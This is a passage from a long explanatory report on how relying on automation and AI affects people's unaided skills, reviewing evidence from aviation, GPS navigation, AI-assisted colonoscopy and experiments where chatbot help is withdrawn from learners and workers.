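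Survey respondents described pilots who avoid flying by hand for fear that flight data monitoring will flag them. Their fear is understandable. Suppose the software flags one in 500 approaches flown on autopilot and one in 50 flown by hand. Over 100 approaches, a pilot who flies half of them by hand can expect about 1.1 flags, while a colleague who always uses autopilot can expect 0.2. The first pilot has the worse record, despite probably being better prepared for an autopilot failure.

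The data can also make the whole group look more skilled than it is. Pilots choose when to fly by hand, and they are supposed to choose quiet periods. One respondent said that less experienced pilots practise less. The recorded hand-flown approaches therefore come disproportionately from experienced pilots in easy conditions, and they don't show how less experienced pilots would cope in bad weather.

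EASA asks airlines to use flight data to monitor how manual flying affects deviations from normal precision. This is a sensible way to protect passengers, but pilots could practice less if they think the results will count against them. Airlines could ease that worry by comparing hand-flown approaches only with other hand-flown approaches, and by keeping practice flights out of decisions about promotion or discipline. Advani said his next survey, planned for 2026, would be completely anonymous.

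The same thing could happen in an office. If an advice service scores its staff on the quality of every letter, an adviser who sometimes writes without AI will look worse than one who never does. The scores would then discourage the practice that keeps advisers able to write without AI if they have to.

### What does not carry over to people without a licence

Every airline pilot has at some point passed a test of the skills that automation later took over. Casner and colleagues caution that their results depend on this initial mastery and might not hold for pilots with weaker early training. Nobody has ever certified that the tenant could write a sound complaint, and her son never learned to write one, so evidence that a well-learned skill can survive disuse doesn't apply to him.

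Pilots best retained the skill of steering an aircraft, which has few counterparts in the work people give to AI. Putting four months of events in order or noticing that a draft omits a date is more like navigation and fault-finding, which they retained less well. This suggests the tenant's skill could fade fairly quickly. But she may keep more of it than Casner's pilots did, because she reads and writes every day for other reasons, whereas they never used radio beacons without the computer.

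A tenant who loses her AI system also has more time than the crew of flight 447, who had minutes. She can usually spend an evening looking up the rules or ring someone for help. She doesn't need to keep every skill ready for immediate use, so judging by aviation would probably lead us to overestimate how much unassisted ability an ordinary person needs.

In one respect the tenant is worse off than a pilot. When an autopilot disconnects, the crew knows it has to take over, but an AI system's draft reads just as fluently when its advice is bad. Her problem is more like the silent instrument faults in Casner's simulator, except that a pilot with a faulty altimeter can check the others on the panel, while the tenant has to find a second opinion herself.

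Aviation can also act on test results. Airlines pay for simulator time, and regulators can stop a pilot from flying until she passes. They can justify this because hundreds of passengers may depend on her, whereas the tenant mostly risks her own claim. No government could reasonably forbid the tenant to use AI until she passed a letter-writing test, and few people would take one every six months. A public body could test a sample of volunteers to learn how well people manage without AI, but it couldn't make anyone practise.

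## What satellite navigation does to finding one's own way

Finding one's way is probably the best-studied everyday skill that people have handed to a device. It resembles the tenant's letter-writing more than flying does, since nobody needs a licence for it and no employer pays for practice. There is fairly good evidence that people who follow GPS on a phone or in a car learn less about their route, but much weaker evidence that they become worse at finding their way in general.

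### Mental maps and learned turns

People who find their way without GPS use two strategies. They can build a mental map by learning where landmarks lie in relation to one another, or learn a chain of actions, such as turning left at the church. Learned turns let a driver follow a familiar route without thinking, but they no longer work if she approaches the church from the other side. Mental maps rely on the hippocampus, which is heavily involved in memory for events, while learned turns rely on the caudate nucleus, which is involved in habits. Damage to one of these regions impairs the strategy that relies on it but not the other.

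In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) expected heavy GPS users to build fewer mental maps even when they had no GPS, because following its directions resembles following learned turns. They used two virtual mazes to find out whether people were relying on mental maps or learned turns.

In one maze, twelve paths lead out from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. Participants see two neighbouring paths at a time and learn which one holds an object. They might remember that the object lies just to the right of the pyramids, or just remember to go left when they see the pyramids. Both methods work until the test, when the researchers pair each path with its neighbour on the other side. The object hasn't moved, but a path that was on the left of its pair is now on the right. Someone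 with a mental map still finds the object, while someone who learned to go left takes the wrong path.

In the other maze, barriers block four of the eight paths. Participants collect objects from the open paths, then the barriers disappear and they have to collect the rest without revisiting those paths. Once they can do this, the researchers repeat the task with a wall that hides the landmarks. People with a mental map do worse because they can't see the landmarks they use to orient themselves, while people who memorised a sequence of turns can carry on as before. Participants also draw a map of the maze and explain how they solved it, and the researchers score how much each explanation relied on landmarks.

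### Fifty drivers, and thirteen of them three years later

Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. Interviewers asked each person how much they used GPS in a typical week, how long they had used it and how their use had changed, in order to estimate their lifetime hours of use. Questionnaires measured how often people relied on GPS in various situations and how dependent on it they felt.

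About three years later, the researchers invited everyone back for a follow-up they hadn't originally planned. Many of the participants, mostly undergraduates, had moved away or couldn't be reached, and thirteen returned. The table shows how lifetime hours of use correlated with the original scores, and how hours of use between the two sessions correlated with the change in each score. A dagger marks the results the paper counts as significant.

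| Measure | Lifetime hours (50 drivers) | Hours since first session (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve paths: attempts needed to learn | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Twelve paths: score on first test trial | −0.22† | 0.05 |
| Twelve paths: score on second test trial | −0.08 | −0.68† |
| Twelve paths: both test trials combined | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Eight paths: attempts needed to learn | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Eight paths: errors while learning | 0.02 | −0.18 |
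| Eight paths: errors with landmarks hidden | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Quality of the map drawn | −0.22† | −0.52† |
| Use of a mental map, from explanation | −0.20† | −0.27 |
| Landmarks used | −0.21† | −0.32† |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26† | −0.57 |

In the original session, drivers with more lifetime hours drew poorer maps, noticed fewer landmarks and relied less on mental maps. But they learned both mazes about as quickly as everyone else. Hiding the landmarks also hurt their performance as much as the others', although it should have hurt less if they relied on learned turns.

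The correlations are small too. The largest, −0.26, means that GPS hours account for about 7 per cent of the variation in how many landmarks people noticed. Dahmani and Bohbot used one-sided intervals to judge significance because they had predicted the direction of the effect. In the more usual two-sided test, a correlation among 50 people has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and none of the correlations with lifetime GPS hours is that large.

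The correlations in the retest are larger, but with 13 people a large correlation can easily arise by chance. The interval around −0.68 runs from −0.91, close to a perfect relationship, to −0.10, almost none. The pattern in the twelve-path maze also changed between sessions. Lifetime hours went with worse scores on the first test trial but not the second, whereas recent hours went with a decline on the second trial but not the first. The second trial also measures whether people learn from their mistakes, so the two trials needn't agree exactly, but a real decline in mental mapping ought to show up in both.

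The retest provides some evidence. Including a second set of correlations, for changes in how much people relied on GPS, 7 out of 22 met the paper's threshold, more than we would expect by chance if the correlations were independent. But they all come from the same 13 people, and several measure nearly the same thing. Everyone in the group used GPS, so the retest also can't show how scores change over three years without it. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions. The retest is at most a reason to run a planned study with several hundred people.

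### Do poor navigators simply use GPS more?

People who are bad at finding their way may use GPS more, which could produce these correlations even if GPS did no harm. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation. They say that if people were using GPS to compensate, heavy users should have rated their own sense of direction as poor, but the correlation between lifetime hours of GPS use and self-rated sense of direction was only 0.07.

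This is reasonable evidence against deliberate compensation, but it depends on people knowing how well they navigate. In this study, self-ratings were unrelated to any score in the eight-path maze. In the twelve-path maze, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the test. A person could therefore have weak spatial memory without knowing it and use GPS because her journeys go better with it. Or she might take little interest in her surroundings, and so both leave the GPS on and notice fewer landmarks in a maze.

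The same argument is even weaker for the retest. Dahmani and Bohbot found no significant correlation between GPS use over the three years and change in self-rated sense of direction, and took this to mean that GPS caused the decline in spatial memory. But the interval for that correlation runs from −0.92 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be almost anything.

Other studies do link GPS use to a lower self-rated sense of direction. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, combined results from 18 studies and found an average correlation of −0.25 between the two. They think causation may run both ways, with poor navigators using GPS more and then getting less practice. They also judged 69 per cent of the studies in their wider review to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

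Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, separated feeling dependent on GPS from using it. They had 61 people learn the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus, then point to buildings they couldn't see and place all eight on a map. People who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (a correlation of −0.34). Reported use of turn-by-turn directions had a weaker, statistically non-significant relationship with performance (−0.23), and using GPS to plan routes or check traffic had none. These results fit the idea that GPS makes people poor navigators no better than the idea that poor navigators feel they need GPS.

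### Larger samples and a three-month trial

The largest test of unaided performance found no loss. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) asked more than 800 people in the United States to play Sea Hero Quest, a phone game whose scores predict how well people find their way in real streets. Players study a map, close it, then steer a boat to a series of checkpoints from memory. How much they relied on GPS had almost no relationship with how far they travelled to reach the checkpoints. With this many participants, the study would very probably have detected correlations as large as those in the Montreal study.

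The studies don't flatly contradict each other. Yavuz and colleagues asked about the past month, not lifetime hours, and remembering a map is different from building one mentally while exploring a maze. In an interview for *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Dolan, 2024), Yavuz limited the result to "wayfinding in new places with a map". But that is close to what someone without her GPS would do with a map on a railway station wall, so it may be the more useful test of exit options.

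Age could matter as well. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) found that older people who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests of navigation, possibly because they learned to navigate before GPS was common. If so, younger people might still fail to develop the skill. He, Protzko and colleagues (2021), in *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?*, surveyed 1,065 adults of all ages and considered their results consistent with this worry, but they relied on self-ratings. Much better evidence is hard to get because few young adults grew up without GPS and could serve as a comparison group.

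The best test would assign people to use GPS or do without it for years, then have them all find their way around an unfamiliar place. *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses* (Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that came closest, which lasted three months. Seventeen people used glasses that displayed GPS directions, while 16 others walked without GPS. The researchers tested everyone in a virtual city before and after, and found no effect on their ability to navigate or point to places without a map.

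This null result is weak evidence too. People joined the GPS group partly because they were willing to wear the glasses, so the groups weren't randomly assigned. The glasses often malfunctioned, and participants spent an average of only about 15 hours walking or cycling with them as intended, which is very little compared with years of daily driving with GPS.

### Not learning a route is different from losing the ability

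Experiments give clearer results when they test people's memory of a route they have just taken. In *Assessing the Effect of a Visual Navigational System on Route-Learning* (2021), ten people drove a route with GPS and eleven drove it with brief spoken directions from the experimenter. When they drove it again without help, the GPS group made the right choice at 71 per cent of junctions and the other group at 84 per cent. On a route with 20 junctions, that would mean about six mistakes for the GPS group and three for the other.

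Dahmani and Bohbot describe an earlier experiment in which Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk six routes. Some used GPS, some used maps, and some walked each route unaided after an experimenter had shown them the way once. The GPS group was worse at pointing back to the start and drawing the route than the group that had been shown the way.

Experimental results are mixed. Miola and colleagues list six experiments that compared GPS with a map, a compass, asking for directions or no aid, and then tested what people had learned about the area. Two found that the GPS group had learned less, two found no difference, and two found that the GPS group did better on some measure. In one of the last two, though, people still had the GPS during the test. Across both experiments and surveys, the average correlation between GPS use and knowledge of an area was −0.18.

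In Münzer and colleagues' 2012 experiment, which the review includes, people with turn-by-turn directions took fewer wrong turns than people with a map or a compass, but they learned less about the layout of the area.

None of this shows that anyone has lost an ability. A driver who can't repeat yesterday's route may be as good as ever at learning new ones, and she could probably learn yesterday's by driving it once or twice with the GPS off. A withdrawal test on a route people have already driven with GPS would measure how well they know that route. To measure their general ability to learn routes, researchers have to take people somewhere new and let them learn it without GPS, as they did with the mazes, the virtual campus and Sea Hero Quest.

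Miola and colleagues found no significant relationship between GPS use and wayfinding, meaning how well people reach a destination. But eight of the nine experiments they reviewed measured people while they were using GPS, so the finding is of little help in judging unassisted ability. They note that there is little evidence on how people find their way once GPS is gone.

Gaps in knowledge can still add up. Someone who has followed GPS around her own town for ten years may not know how to reach the hospital without it, even if her ability to learn routes is intact. During an outage, she is as lost as someone who no longer has that ability. But she can recover much faster, by learning one route at a time without any training in navigation.

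### What the loss costs in choice

Suppose the tenant's complaint leads to a hearing in a town she has never visited, and her phone dies as she gets off the train. She can look at the map outside the station, follow signs to the town centre and ask someone where the court is. She might arrive fifteen minutes later than with GPS. If she allowed some spare time, she has lost nothing serious, so she has an exit option even with a poor sense of direction.

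If a person wants to give up her navigation app for good, perhaps because it sells records of where she has been, she can switch to another one or study a map before she leaves home. She may also need to give up less than she expects. In surveys of 249 people by Topete and colleagues, participants used GPS less in places they knew, and they used it most for estimates of time and traffic. Even a skilled navigator would need some other way to learn of a crash on the motorway.

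Distrust is easier to deal with here than with the letter, because road signs will often contradict a GPS that sends her the wrong way, and she will at least notice when she fails to arrive. A bad draft gives her no such warning. She therefore needs much less skill of her own to supervise a navigation app than to supervise an AI system that advises her on compensation.

These fallbacks depend on other people maintaining them. A council might stop replacing street maps because everyone has a phone, and a passer-by who follows GPS everywhere may be unable to give directions to the court.

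GPS can also add to people's choices. The study of older drivers links GPS use to driving mobility and suggests that it depends more on people's confidence than on their ability. For a woman of seventy-five who would otherwise visit only places she already knows, GPS may be worth far more than the practice she loses by using it.

The title of USC Dornsife's *Yes, GPS apps make you worse at navigating* continues "but that's OK". The first claim is stronger than the evidence supports, but the second seems right for most people in most towns. It is less true in the Arctic, where a traveller has no street signs to follow and probably nobody to ask. Inuit travellers have traditionally found their way there by wind, snowdrifts and the stars. Dahmani and Bohbot note that the most direct GPS route there is rarely the best, because it doesn't account for safety, and that relying too heavily on the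 device can be fatal if it breaks down.

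## What doctors can detect after an AI aid is removed

Neither Casner's pilots nor Dahmani and Bohbot's drivers had scores from before they began using automation. Endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, often do have such scores, because hospitals record what they find. They pass a camera through the large bowel and look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them.

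An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. But the rate also depends on the patients. In the Polish study described below, doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and in 15 per cent of younger ones, so a shift in the mix of patients can easily be mistaken for a change in skill.

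The AI aid, called computer-aided detection, analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove. In randomised trials, the aid raised detection rates by about 8 percentage points on average, though many studies of everyday practice found no benefit.

### A fall of six points in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres installed AI in late 2021, and from then on the date determined whether a colonoscopy used it. So unlike pilots, who can choose when to fly by hand, the doctors couldn't save their unaided work for easy patients.

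The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about the three months before AI was installed with those from about the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with AI in place. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

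The study compared unaided colonoscopies from before and after the centres adopted AI, with no similar centre that continued without AI over the same months. The patients also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later unaided group included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but it was also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The adjustment only divided patients into those under 60 and those over, and the records lacked a reason for the examination for more than a third of them.

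The AI-assisted procedures add to this doubt. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the 28.4 per cent they found before they had AI. They may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, but the rates with and without AI would also both be lower if the new patients had fewer adenomas.

Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent and from 29.4 to 21.0 per cent. At the other two, they fell from 22.9 to 19.0 per cent and from 21.7 to 20.9 per cent. Regression to the mean could explain why the best centres fell most, but it would normally raise the rates at the weaker ones, and those fell too. The study has no record of how long doctors spent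 looking, so they may have been more rushed.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, critics also objected that two other measures, adenomas per colonoscopy and advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas stayed level, but they tend to be larger, and a doctor who searched a little less carefully would probably miss the small ones first.

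If the fall was real, the doctors may not have lost skill through disuse. They still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, and people with an average of 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's box might search less thoroughly when no box will appear. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a habit may be quicker to reverse than a lost skill.

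Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off and audit doctors' results with and without it separately. Separate audits would be useful, and easy where the AI switches off automatically according to the date. The study gives less support for scheduling practice without AI, because the Polish doctors already had a great deal of such practice. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

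### No decline over three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre put AI in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, leaving 2,356 procedures in each group. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. They worked both with and without AI throughout, and the study excluded procedures by novices.

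The researchers tracked each group's performance with cumulative summation, which keeps a running total of how far results are above or below an expected level. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25 per cent before the AI was introduced improved in their unaided procedures. Those who started below 25 per cent showed no significant change. Chance alone would tend to pull high scorers down and lift low scorers, so the first result is more reassuring, while the second could hide a small loss.

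The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this the first robust evidence that long-term AI use doesn't deskill endoscopists, but that claim is too strong. As the editorial notes, the study took place at a single centre and its research team included developers of the AI system. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors often improve over three years, and these doctors might have improved more without AI.

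The study also led to a dispute about what doctors should be looking for. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors had found more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggested that AI may distract doctors with trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team reported 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. These cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, too big for AI to make much difference, so the team thought the matching had probably missed some difference between the two groups of patients. This seems the likelier explanation, but imperfect matching would also weaken the study's main result.

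### Taking the AI away in Norway

The Polish and Japanese doctors were all still using AI in some of their work when researchers measured their unaided performance. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) removed it entirely. (Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.) Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

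The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp and judged it to be 5 millimetres or larger. This measure, which they used instead of counting adenomas, doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue, but doctors differ in how they estimate size.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after v before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
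| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last. The inexperienced doctors' overall rate seems to have risen by more than four points, but their odds ratio, which allows for differences between doctors, is close to 1. The two measures differ because three of the seven doctors, all with below-average rates, did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase, so the better detectors counted for more in the overall rate.

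It does not allow for differences between patients. In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors' patients were older (a median age of 61, up from 56) and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes should have made polyps more common and could have hidden a loss of skill. These doctors were also still learning. Their last-phase procedures came an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, and they might have improved over that time if they had not used AI.

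The experienced doctors are a better test of deskilling, but they found no more polyps with AI than without it. Some disliked its sound signal, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may be less enthusiastic about a tool meant to improve them. People who benefit little from an aid have probably not come to rely on it, so they have little to lose when it is removed.

### Whether the three studies conflict

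| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| What counted | Any adenoma | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| AI use when tested without it | Continuing on other days | Continuing in other rooms | Ended |
| Time covered | About 3 months either side | 3 years | Three phases over about a year (experienced) or two (inexperienced) |
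| Unaided detection | Fell by 6 points | Did not decline | Did not change significantly |

A significant fall in one study and a non-significant change in another can be consistent with the same true effect. The Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89 and the interval for experienced Norwegian doctors from 0.76 to 1.12, so any odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 lies within both. For a doctor who starts with a detection rate of 28 per cent, that would mean a loss of two to five percentage points. The Japanese result is a learning curve rather than an odds ratio, so it can't be compared in the same way, but it makes a loss close to five points less likely, at least for people who go on using AI for years.

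Different outcome measures could explain some of the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results. If doctors accustomed to AI mainly miss adenomas smaller than 5 millimetres, the Polish detection rate would fall while the Norwegian measure stayed the same. That would also fit the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland. The six-point fall would then be less harmful to patients than it appears, because very small polyps seldom become dangerous.

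Timing could matter too. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss goes away once doctors stop using the AI. The two designs correspond to different reasons for needing a fallback. The Polish doctors were like someone who uses AI every week and loses it for a day in an outage, while the Norwegian doctors were like someone who has stopped using it for good. A person could do badly in the first situation and recover within weeks. But unless the Japanese doctors had an early dip and later made it up, timing can't explain their result, because they were also still using AI.

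The three studies therefore don't clearly conflict. Together they make a large and lasting loss among experienced endoscopists unlikely, but the loss could be small or brief, or there could be none.

### A trial that could settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. A simple version would randomly assign half the doctors to start using AI now and the other half to start a year later. Throughout the year, all of them would do some colonoscopies without AI, on dates they didn't choose. Detection rates among the doctors still waiting for AI would show the effect of changes in patients, workload and ordinary learning over the same months. At the end of the year, the researchers could take AI away from the first group and track its unaided detection rate weekly to see whether any loss disappears.

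A trial would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28 to 25 per cent. It would need even more because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. The experienced Norwegian doctors did just over 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase. The trial should also record how long doctors spend looking and the size of every adenoma they find.

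A cheaper addition would be to show all the doctors the same recorded colonoscopies, in which the researchers already know where the polyps are. This would remove differences between patients, but it wouldn't show whether a doctor had become careless in moving the camera.

### Other specialties

There is less evidence from the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, relied on a single study of doctors' unaided skill after using AI, the Polish one, and did not include the Japanese or Norwegian results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans.

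Staff who plan radiation doses for cancer patients told interviewers that they had become less sharp at planning by hand since they began using AI. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports these accounts, along with an informal exercise in which a couple of planners had to make a plan from scratch. The exercise had no earlier scores for comparison, but these reports are a reason to test planners properly. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) cites a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Surveys like this are even weaker evidence, because doctors may misjudge their own ability, as pilots did after time away from flying.

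A breast-screening experiment found a much larger effect, but the radiologists still had the AI, so it didn't measure what they could do without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they normally caught 71 per cent of cancers but only 39 per cent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also spent less time looking at the cancers it had missed. A radiologist could do well when tested without the AI and still miss cancers when using it because the AI missed them.

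## What experiments show when AI help is withdrawn from learners and workers

The endoscopists had mastered their skill long before they had AI. Most chatbot experiments test what happens when AI is withdrawn from people who are learning something new or practising what they half remember from school. In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, which the colonoscopy studies did not do. Even so, some groups do worse after using AI, some do better, and several do about the same.

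### Fractions and reading

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 American adults 12 fraction problems, then three more as a test. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar disappeared without warning before the test. Participants could skip any problem and earned nothing extra for correct answers.

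On the test, people who had been given AI solved 57 per cent of the problems and people who had worked alone solved 74 per cent. The true effect is probably smaller. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were weak at fractions.

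In a second experiment, with 667 people, everyone first tried three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded those who got all three wrong. This time they lost about the same share of each group (12 and 13 per cent), and the gap on the test was six percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment. A third experiment, with 201 people, used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test.

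| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second version of the fractions experiment.

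Skipped problems counted as wrong, so part of each gap comes from people giving up. If the AI group would have solved every extra problem it skipped, skipping would explain about half the gap in all three experiments. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary work feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Both are plausible. But people lost nothing by giving up on these tests, whereas the tenant has a leak to get repaired. A few minutes of AI use might therefore do less harm to work that matters to the person doing it.

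At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Only the people who asked for answers did worse than the comparison group, which never had AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who used it differently may also have differed in ability. Those who ignored it practised much as the comparison group did, yet scored 12 points higher. They were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start, even though the three easy problems had shown no significant difference between the groups.

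The random assignment helps to estimate how much this matters. If the AI had no effect on people who asked for hints or ignored it, the six-point loss across the whole group must come from the 61 per cent who asked for answers, who would have lost about 10 points on average. That is close to the 12-point gap in the table. On that assumption, differences between the people probably explain only a small part of the gap.

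### School mathematics and the question of how many classrooms

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known field experiment, published in 2025, with nearly 1,000 pupils in Turkish high schools. One group practised mathematics with a chatbot that would give them answers, another with an AI tutor that offered hints written by teachers, and a third without AI. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the tutor than without AI. In the exam that followed, which all pupils took without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the group that had never had AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as that group.

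In October 2026 Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the published data and found the exam loss much less certain. The experiment assigned whole classrooms to each kind of practice. Pupils in one classroom share a teacher and a timetable, so 2,848 results from 44 classrooms contain less information than the same number from unconnected pupils. The original analysis allowed for this, but its method can overstate certainty when there are few classrooms. In addition, six of the 13 classrooms with the unrestricted chatbot had teachers who taught no classroom in another group, which makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's.

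The estimated loss remained 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. But with methods designed for small numbers of classrooms, its p-value rose from 0.02 to about 0.11, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5. Without an adjustment for teachers, the estimated loss fell to 2 points. The tutor's advantage over the unrestricted chatbot in the exam was also no longer significant.

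The gains in practice scores hold up in the reanalysis. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 36 points but had no detectable effect on exam scores. The exam loss is still the best single estimate of the unrestricted chatbot's effect on exam scores, and it is close to the six points in Liu's second experiment. But pupils sat the exam minutes after practising, on problems paired with the practice ones, so the exam can't show whether a loss would last.

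### Learning to program

The largest loss was found in a study of professional work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without AI. Those who had AI then understood the library's concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults in it. On average, they did not finish significantly faster. Those who delegated all the coding saved some time but learned less.

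Developers need to read code and find faults to supervise an AI system, so this result bears on their ability to check an AI's work as well as to work without it. However, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* tested only 52 developers, so the true difference in scores could be much smaller or larger than the 0.74 standard deviations it reported (a unit based on how widely scores spread). Shen and Tamkin also identified six ways of using the AI, three of which kept people thinking and preserved what they learned. As in Liu's experiment, people chose for themselves how to use the AI.

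Other programming studies have not found the same loss. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), a large university study from the Technical University of Munich, reports that AI improved students' work on the tasks but made no significant difference to their understanding of the concepts. Kazemitabaar and colleagues found in 2023 that learners who had used AI were 0.41 standard deviations better at modifying code a week later.

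### Letters and essays that improved

*Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the tenant's case, in which people practised writing cover letters for job applications. Those who practised with an AI tool spent less time, pressed fewer keys and reported less effort than those who practised alone, but they improved more. On a test a day later, their advantage was 0.41 standard deviations.

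People who practised with the AI tool may have learned by reading good examples. In a further experiment, people who only saw an AI-written letter, and could not edit it, did as well as those who practised with the tool. The revised paper, *Coach not crutch* (2025), suggests that AI can teach by providing personalised, high-quality examples.

If this applies to complaints, the tenant may have learned how to order events and how formal to be from two years of AI drafts, provided she read them. It is less clear that she would learn which remedy to ask for, because a draft that asks for the wrong one looks just as good. A test after one day also can't show what happens to someone who reads examples for two years and never writes.

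In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Some could use any AI they liked, while the others had a search engine and ordinary sources. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, they came back for another test and a second essay, also without AI.

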